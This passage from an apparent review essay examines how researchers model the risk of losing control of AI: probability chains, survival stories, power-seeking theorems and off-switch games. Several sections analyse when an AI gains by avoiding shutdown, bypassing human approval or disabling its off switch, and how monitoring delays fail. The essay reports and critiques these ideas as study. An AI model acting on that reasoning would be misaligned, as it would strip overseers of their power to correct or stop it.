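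Other inputs have even less support. The model uses a 60% chance that sandboxing fails. For this, the appendix cites games in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out, and it states that no source gives the range it uses. Many entries have a similar note. The number of barriers is also a choice, since nothing in the literature fixes it at three. Adding one more barrier with a 50% failure rate to every path would halve the result to about 6%.

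The preprint's 12.8% and the survey medians it quotes, 5–14%, also describe different events. The medians are for existential risk. The closest consequence in the bowtie is "human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction", which the model gives a probability of 0.128 × 0.2275, or 2.9%. Comparing that figure with the medians removes most of the apparent agreement. The comparison with the surveys is not evidence for the 12.8% or against the 2.9%.

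### Whether a tree is the right shape

Better numbers would fix some of this, but Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) doubt that they will be available soon in their workshop paper, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Analysts can quantify a cyberattack using a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records. Loss of control has no agreed breakdown into steps, there have been no catastrophic cases so far, and tests of how often AI systems are inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply the inputs.

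They also set aside unquantified fault trees, event trees and bowties. All three trace an accident to parts that failed and assume a recognisable event that sets things off. If companies lose control gradually, there may be no such event, and every part may be working as designed. One of their examples is a system that monitors AI agents inside a company with a thirty-minute delay. Both the monitor and the agent work, but an agent can do a lot in half an hour. A tree has no obvious place for this delay. An analyst could add "monitor responds too late" as a failure, but would have to think of it first, and they argue that other methods make people think of it. They also checked AI developers' published safety frameworks to see who is supposed to control what. They found a named role with authority to expand an AI's deployment early but no matching role with authority to cut it back, though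 they note that such a role may exist without appearing in public documents.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the barriers but give no probability of extinction. They follow several routes to catastrophe, some of which need no rogue AI, and ask for separate evidence that something harmful starts, that it spreads, that people fail to stop it, and that they cannot recover. They define the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), but admit that neither term has an agreed unit. Errors are harder to find here than in the bowtie, largely because there is much less to recalculate.

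## Arguments broken into premises with probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists six claims that together amount to a catastrophe, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. Carlsmith wrote the long report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. A commenter suggested this chain of premises as an answer to Cowen's challenge.

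The claims are about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could gain from power over people. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
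2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
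6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future could be.

Loss of control is premise 5. Premise 6 is a judgement about value, since someone might think that the AIs would run things well.

Carlsmith's probabilities are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Each one after the first is conditional, which means that it assumes all the earlier premises are true. With a vertical bar for "given", the calculation is

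P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This formula is exact and does not require the premises to be independent, unlike the 2026 bowtie, which requires independent barriers. The first five premises alone give 5.4%, Carlsmith's implied probability of permanent loss of control by this route.

In May 2022 he added a note that raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the six premises. He still put the probability that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits in November 2025, when he wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* about joining the AI company that makes Claude.

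Carlsmith had meanwhile cut the report to less than half its length, as he announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023). Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) published the short version in *Essays on Longtermism*, a peer-reviewed collection from Oxford University Press. The argument has now been peer-reviewed, as Cowen requested, but it still lacks the data he asked for.

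### How far the product moves

Small changes to every premise add up quickly. The table below lowers and then raises each of the first five figures by ten percentage points. The last column comes from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who chose his figures off the cuff in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | Soares |
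|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar harm | 65% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 50% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% | 69% |

A disagreement of ten percentage points is modest on questions like these, but it moves the answer from 1.8% to 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures. He reported a total of 3% in the Alignment Newsletter and later thought it should be about 4%.

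A reader in late 2026 might also put the first two premises close to 100%, because companies now sell AI agents and compete to make them more capable. With the other four unchanged, the product is 9.9%, so the estimate nearly doubles without any change in views about alignment. But the other four probably should change. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 covers every date up to 2070, and he remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time. Soares told him that he would give much better odds if such AI came after 2070. The chain contains no variable for the date, so it can't be used to calculate how much premise 3 should rise.

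### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Soares thinks the method itself makes the answer too low. People who worry about AI call this the multi-stage fallacy, and their usual example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and got 2%. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain tends to put each step near 50%, so n steps give about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

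Carlsmith had anticipated this. His appendix has a three-premise version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, so halving the number of premises didn't move his estimate towards 12.5%. This is only weak evidence in his favour, since he was used to the six-premise figures by then and had tried to make the versions agree. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six, a small drop in the direction he had predicted.

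Shading each probability down matters because the errors compound. Understating each of six probabilities by a tenth understates their product by nearly half (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). But avoiding extreme numbers lowers the product if the true figures are near 100% and raises it if they are near zero. Carlsmith's example of the second case is a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone reluctant to give those steps tiny probabilities will overestimate the result enormously. So the objection works only if the true figures are high, and Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether they are.

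The premises' probabilities can be multiplied if each is conditional on the earlier premises, but conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 82% and the third 89%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5%. Someone who labels each figure "given the earlier premises" but still estimates 50% for each step will get 12.5%.

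Carlsmith's figures do not rise like this, and he accepted part of the criticism. He was considering raising premise 5, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, the damage may well continue. Doubling that premise to 80% would double the total to about 10%. He also suggested making any shared cause a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, that premise would be that he was an effective campaigner. For AI, it might be that progress will be very sudden, or that governments and institutions are generally incompetent. He doubted that a single cause affected every premise, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how well institutions respond to it.

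A chain of premises also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. Carlsmith agrees that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone could build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he told Soares that he doubted they made up as much as half of the risk. If he is right, the total on his original figures stays below about 10%. The estimate doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or a gradual handover in which people give up control willingly and nothing expensive goes wrong first.

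Soares also objects that Carlsmith's argument requires several claims to hold together for catastrophe, but not for survival. Carlsmith restated his argument as a case for survival, but in that version humanity is safe if any one of six things goes right, so giving each a probability near 50% puts the chance of survival near 63 in 64. Soares replied with an argument in which survival needs three things at once: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. He gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, as an illustration and not as his own view, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that the result depends on whether survival needs all three, which is far from certain. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thinks Carlsmith should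 have asked how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it avoids a catastrophe.

Arithmetic cannot decide between these arrangements, any more than it could settle the gate that Barrett and Baum marked "AND/OR?".

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, a refereed paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from only two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then asks how one of these premises might turn out false. It describes four "survival stories" and the main obstacles to each:

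- Technical plateau: the science proves too difficult. But a great deal of money and talent is going into AI, and millions of AIs at roughly human level might be dangerous enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But developers are in a race, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years.
- Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. But they would compete with people for resources and might resist attempts to control them.
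- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But every method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier stories having failed. The probability of destruction is 6.25% if each story has a 50% chance of success, about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. An "alignment fan" who gives the four stories a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

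The argument starts from two premises but still multiplies several probabilities, since the 6.25% is the product of four 50% chances. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a fifth story for any other way of surviving. Giving that story a 50% chance would lower the result to 3.1%, below their threshold. Merging the two plateaus into a single story with a 50% chance would raise it to 12.5%.

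The paper has a better argument that does not depend on the number of stories. Someone who sees a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk at or below 5%. This reverses Cowen's burden of proof, because an optimist must now name and defend a way of surviving. The exercise is useful, but the survival stories are about as speculative as the stories of destruction, as the paper more or less admits.

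Their 5% also measures something different from Carlsmith's. It covers the next few thousand years, which makes oversight much harder to rely on, because a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year leaves only about a 5% chance of getting through three thousand years. Their "existential risk" includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but explicitly excludes mere loss of control, in which AIs hold political power and let people run their private lives. It would count as a survival story if AIs seized the Earth and kept people in a sort of wildlife refuge, so their calculation gives no probability for loss of control.

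The four stories can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts further development, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Better oversight has made a ban less likely, much as confining an AI made it harder to teach it human values in the example from Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy.

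The referees missed some small errors. For someone who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25%, the paper puts the risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴), since 24% is the result for five stories. Cappelen and colleagues also write that the strongest optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. That is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three. These errors don't damage the argument, but they suggest that nobody rechecked the calculations.

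### Premises with sliders

Each premise in these arguments rests on further disputes, which *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) attempts to map. The project's members reviewed the literature, consulted experts and extended Ben Cottier and Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements. Their map starts with analogies and general expectations about AI, then covers the possible routes to very capable machines, how suddenly their abilities might grow, and whether training could produce a system that pursues goals of its own. It ends with ways of losing control. The members also built a first software version of the map that can take in probabilities.

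*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the same project, presents an interactive model built on Carlsmith's premises. The user sets six probabilities with sliders, and the program multiplies them. One example setting gives a risk of 0.37%. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to assess Carlsmith's report, and users can compare their result with the reviewers' estimates, which had a median of 9.15%. The program also fits a curve to the spread of these estimates. On that curve, about a tenth of experts put the risk above 17%, and about a twentieth put it above 27%.

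Another set of sliders covers arguments from outside the chain, such as the comparison between AI and a second intelligent species. The team also wanted to allow for general scepticism. Superforecasters had agreed with AI specialists on many quantitative predictions about AI but disagreed about the risk, apparently because they distrusted this whole type of argument.

The software helps by doing the multiplication, which makes slips like those in *AI Survival Stories* less likely, and by showing users at once which premise affects their answer most. The team points to a long dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. But every input to the AI model is somebody's judgement, whereas analysts can count the fish around an oil platform and price its removal.

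The fitted curve describes only how much a small group of reviewers disagree. Carlsmith warns that he and the people he talks to about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being worried about it. The weights on the outside arguments have even less support. Nobody has evidence, for example, for counting the chain three times as much as the outside arguments rather than equally. If the chain gives 10% and the outside arguments give 40%, the weighted average is 17.5% with the first weighting and 25% with the second.

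### Where people disagree, and where the numbers come from

Readers can use these models to find which premises account for a disagreement. Soares's 69% is more than thirteen times Carlsmith's 5.1%, and much of the gap comes from premises 3 and 5. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for only those two, he would get 27%.

Their exchange partly explains why they differ on premise 5. Soares thinks few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he expects few warnings. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get. His example is COVID, which cost about ten trillion dollars but which he did not think would lead to a worldwide end to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and thought an AI that killed 50 million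 people could well lead to research bans. Historians could study how often disasters of different sizes have led to lasting restrictions on a technology, which would be more useful than another survey of p(doom).

Even when two people find the premise on which they differ, there may be no observation that would bring them to agree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, concerned and sceptical forecasters looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. In many cases, settling one group's uncertainties would not have persuaded the other.

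These models also lack a mechanism that produces the numbers. An epidemic model calculates the peak of an outbreak from how often people meet and how easily the virus spreads, so it can recalculate the peak if half the population stays at home. If governments doubled their spending on alignment research, Carlsmith would have to choose a new figure for premise 3 by judgment. He explains his current 40% by saying, among other things, that tests would expose many faults before release but that competition would tempt careless developers to go ahead anyway. These reasons are sensible, but they would support 30% or 50% about as well.

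*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes a start by matching his premises to narrower claims, such as the claim that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a claim like that on real systems, but they would still need a way to work out how much a positive result should change the 40%.

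## Theorems about power-seeking and the off switch

Carlsmith chose his probabilities by judgement. Several computer scientists have instead tried to prove one part of the argument, that capable AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown. The informal argument, which predates the proofs, is that a machine can better achieve its goal if it keeps running and has money, computers and information, so machines with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Sceptics answer that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody built a survival instinct into it.

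### Markov decision processes and the 2021 theorem

Most of the proofs use a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The current state and the chosen action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the future matters, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ.

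Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal policies have in common when the reward function varies. The paper passed review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. It treats shutdown as a terminal state, meaning one that the agent can never leave, and it defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

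Here V* is the total reward that the best policy collects from state s onwards, averaged over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets it whatever it does. The factor in front converts the total into roughly a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

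The main results come from counting reward functions. Take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. Suppose the agent maximises its long-run average reward and can reach at least one state besides shutdown where it could stay for ever. Then at least as many shuffles make it optimal to end up somewhere else as make it optimal to shut down. With two or more such states, the number that make it optimal to end up elsewhere can be strictly larger. More generally, if the long-run outcomes down one path include a relabelled copy of those down another, the path with more outcomes tends to be optimal. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them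 resemble the game's own score.

In the simplest case, the agent can end up in shutdown or in any of n other states where it can stay for ever. Each of these end states gets its reward by an independent draw from the same distribution, with no ties. The agent goes to whichever has the highest reward. All n + 1 states are equally likely to be that one, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the agent avoids it with probability

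n/(n + 1)

The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is 50% with one alternative, 67% with two, 90% with nine and 99.9% with 999. It rises because shutdown is one option among a growing number, even though the agent in this calculation has no survival instinct.

The theorems assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that its policy is exactly optimal. The result about shutdown also requires an agent that cares about the distant future. If one door leads to shutdown and the other to a corridor with nine rooms beyond it, a far-sighted agent avoids shutdown 90% of the time. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 compares only the next two states, shutdown and the corridor, so it avoids shutdown half the time.

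Turner and colleagues go beyond these results when they conjecture that, for real AI, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else. The theorem therefore covers an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown, which is only one part of loss of control.

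### Agents that are not optimal

No real system finds the best policy in a complicated world, so a result about optimal agents might not apply to anything people build. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, also at NeurIPS, dropped the assumption of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if someone can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another by shuffling one of its inputs, such as its reward function. Suppose that each input leading to shutdown has n shuffled versions that lead to survival, and that no two of these inputs share a version. Then at least n times as many inputs lead to survival as to shutdown, so the share leading to survival is again at least n/(n + 1).

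In one example, Pac-Man has three possible outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. An agent that values these at 10, 5 and 0 and picks the highest chooses death. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers to the outcomes, two put the 10 on death and four put it on a fruit, so the agent stays alive in two thirds of them. An agent that always picked the lowest-valued outcome would avoid death just as often. The argument excludes only programs that cannot be redirected, such as one that always walks into the ghost.

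Whether the theorem implies that an agent will tend to survive depends on what the agent is rewarded for. In Montezuma's Revenge, another old video game, the player can begin by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose that every first move except down is fatal. If the agent's reward depends on which final screen it reaches, it will tend to go down, because survival leads to many more screens. If its reward depends only on which button it presses first, four fifths of the shuffles favour a fatal move. Turner and Tadepalli regard the second kind of agent as less worrying but also less useful.

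"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that better training methods make agents more retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early method DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. The later method Go-Explore explores widely enough that new rewards should lead it to new destinations. The general speculation is plausible, since people want AI that they can direct to many different tasks. But the paper's argument is only semi-formal even for the video game, and the paper explicitly labels its extension to the real world as speculation.

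### Nobody draws an AI's goals at random

A count of reward functions can be read as a probability only if each function is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the functions aren't equally likely, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

The philosopher David Thorstad takes the point much further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of reassigning the values would make him a criminal, yet he is no more likely to murder her. That likelihood depends on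 how he came to have his values, and the 2021 model leaves out both learning and training.

This objection rules out reading n/(n + 1) as a forecast, but it does not establish that training gives AIs good values. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system with imperfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He supports this empirical claim about training partly by reporting that when he asked GPT-4o to consider infecting everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused, but a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

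Thorstad's other argument concerns how to count the states. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine active end states and one shutdown state, the agent avoids shutdown 90% of the time. If 81 dream states replace shutdown and each has its own randomly drawn reward, the best state is in Dreamland 90% of the time. Designers could then make AI safe just by adding more dream states.

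Nobody would trust that method, because a sensible agent would find all the dream states about equally good. But the same question arises for the nine active states. If they differ only in which corner of a room a robot stands in, it may be better to count them as one, and the figure falls from 90% to 50%. The original count is more reasonable if they are nine meaningfully different futures. Whoever draws the diagram has to decide which differences matter to the agent, and that decision is already an assumption about the agent's goals.

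Preferring to stay switched on also falls far short of planning to take over the world. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To disempower humanity, an agent would have to want a great deal of power and care little about what it does to get it. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this point, and note that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about their people.

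### Optimal behaviour is not learned behaviour

In May 2023, Turner criticized his own theorem in a note he added to his forum post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because he thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do.

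The theorem describes an agent that pursues reward, whereas in training, reward is a signal that the training program uses to adjust a neural network's internal settings. The adjustments make some behaviour more likely, but the finished network need not represent the reward or try to get more of it. A proof about the best way to maximise a reward function may therefore reveal little about a network trained with that function. Turner has since written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

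He is less critical of the 2022 paper, which he thinks might apply to realistic agents. Its theorem can treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, with the reward function as input and the trained network's behaviour as output, so it doesn't assume that the network optimises for reward. But applying the theorem to a modern AI system would require showing that shuffling the rewards in training changes the trained system's behaviour in the way the proof needs. Even that wouldn't show which rewards developers actually use.

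### Random desires without a bias towards survival

In *Instrumental Divergence* (Philosophical Studies), Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and he models this by assigning a random value to each way the world could be. He then asks whether the superintelligence is more likely to choose some acts than others. If it has n acts to choose from, an act counts as convergent, even in a weak sense, only if it has a greater than 1/n chance of being chosen.

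He finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later on. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, which make up most of Bostrom's list of convergent goals.

A small example illustrates the bias against chance. Suppose two acts each guarantee one outcome, and a third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best act 29% of the time, rather than the third of the time we would expect without a bias, because its value is an average of two numbers and averages are less often extreme. A bias of this size is hardly enough to make catastrophe the default, and Gallow concludes that the biases support the view that it is the default weakly at best.

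Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

Tarsney (2025) replies to both Gallow and Thorstad in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses the first position and will accept a small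 risk to reach it.

Survival often fits this description. An agent that stays switched on could usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, so survival adds possibilities and takes none away. The argument assumes that doing nothing carries no penalty, and Tarsney concedes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

In such cases there may be no fact about which position gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally is certain to avoid the one it hates in A, but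 has only a 92% chance of avoiding it in B. An agent that wants just one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it in A and a 25% chance in B. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal.

The problem nearly disappears for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent with almost any goal would prefer that position, unless it had to sacrifice a great deal to reach it or expected to do well anyway. Tarsney's result is therefore more worrying for a world in which one system could overpower everyone than for a world with many systems that hold each other in check. This contrast resembles the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics at Mechanize, and the theorem doesn't show which world to expect.

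Power in this sense also need not come at anyone's expense. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard. He claims only to have partly vindicated one premise of the larger argument.

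Goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirmed, is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationally pursuing a goal does not require an agent to preserve it.

### The off-switch game

The power-seeking theorems start with an agent that has a fixed goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead starts with a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human, but which does not know for certain what that is. IJCAI, another refereed AI conference, published the paper in 2017. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

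Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to the human. Shutdown is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a human who knows the true value: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The robot does best by waiting and leaving its off switch alone, which gains it 0.5, because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The robot waits because the human's decision gives it useful information, so it doesn't need to value obedience.

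### When the incentive to wait disappears

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and also depends on how often the human makes mistakes. The last column below gives the error rate above which the robot does better by bypassing the human, assuming the human is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate that removes the incentive |
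|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | any error at all |

A robot that is completely certain about what to do gains nothing by waiting for a human to decide whether to switch it off, even if the human never makes mistakes. If it expects even one mistake, it does better by not waiting. This can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a system that is confident and wrong would have the same incentive not to wait.

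Their own model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] measures how strongly that chance rises with the action's true value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is more uncertain and when the human has better judgement. If the human's decisions have nothing to do with the action's value, the robot has no reason to wait for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular pattern of human mistakes as unrealistic, and finds that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

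Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be poor at picking useful actions. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, so the method may work least well for the most versatile systems. Waiting must also sacrifice very little value. In the example at even odds, a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 0.5 would remove the robot's reason to wait. Companies use AI agents partly because human approval is slow.

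The original game also assumes that the human knows the action's value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, lets each side see only part of the situation. Suppose the AI has seen evidence that an action is worth +2, while the human reasonably believes that it is worth −1 and would stop it. The AI then does better for the human by disabling the switch, even though both are rational and want the same thing. The paper finds that giving the human more information or the AI less does not always fix this, and can make the AI less willing to defer.

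Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025, forthcoming in Philosophical Studies) disputes two more assumptions. An AI might not value learning, in which case it would gain nothing from the human's decision. Or it might value learning but not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a related problem, which is that an AI with other ways to learn about people's preferences may disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

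All of this assumes that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human, which people who fear loss of control see as the hardest thing to achieve. The game therefore suggests a design goal for someone who can already choose an AI's aims, but it gives little reassurance to anyone else.

### Incentives and probabilities

The theorems show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any survival instinct, because almost any fixed goal can provide one. They also show that a rational agent need not resist shutdown, because an agent that is unsure what people want can gain by letting them decide. One valid model is enough to refute the opposite sweeping claim in each case, and several have passed peer review.

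The 90% in the case with nine alternatives is a share of hypothetical reward functions, and the 0.5 in the off-switch game is a payoff, so neither is a probability of losing control. To estimate that probability from either figure, someone would need to know which goals training produces, how consistently systems pursue them, and how often people would fail to stop a system that resisted. The proofs provide none of this, though experiments on current models could help with the first two.

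Peer review had mixed effects here. Philosophers have answered one another, partly in refereed journals, and have found that the power-seeking argument depends mostly on the assumption of random goals. This exchange is close to what Cowen wanted from a literature. But the 2021 theorem passed review with a view of reward that Turner himself later considered badly misleading, and he published his criticism on a forum.

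## Economic models: races between developers and growth with a risk of extinction

The theorems about power-seeking and off switches describe what an AI would do but leave out the people who build it, which is where economic models start. Some of these models show how competition affects the care developers take, and others work out how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth.

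### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford released it as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

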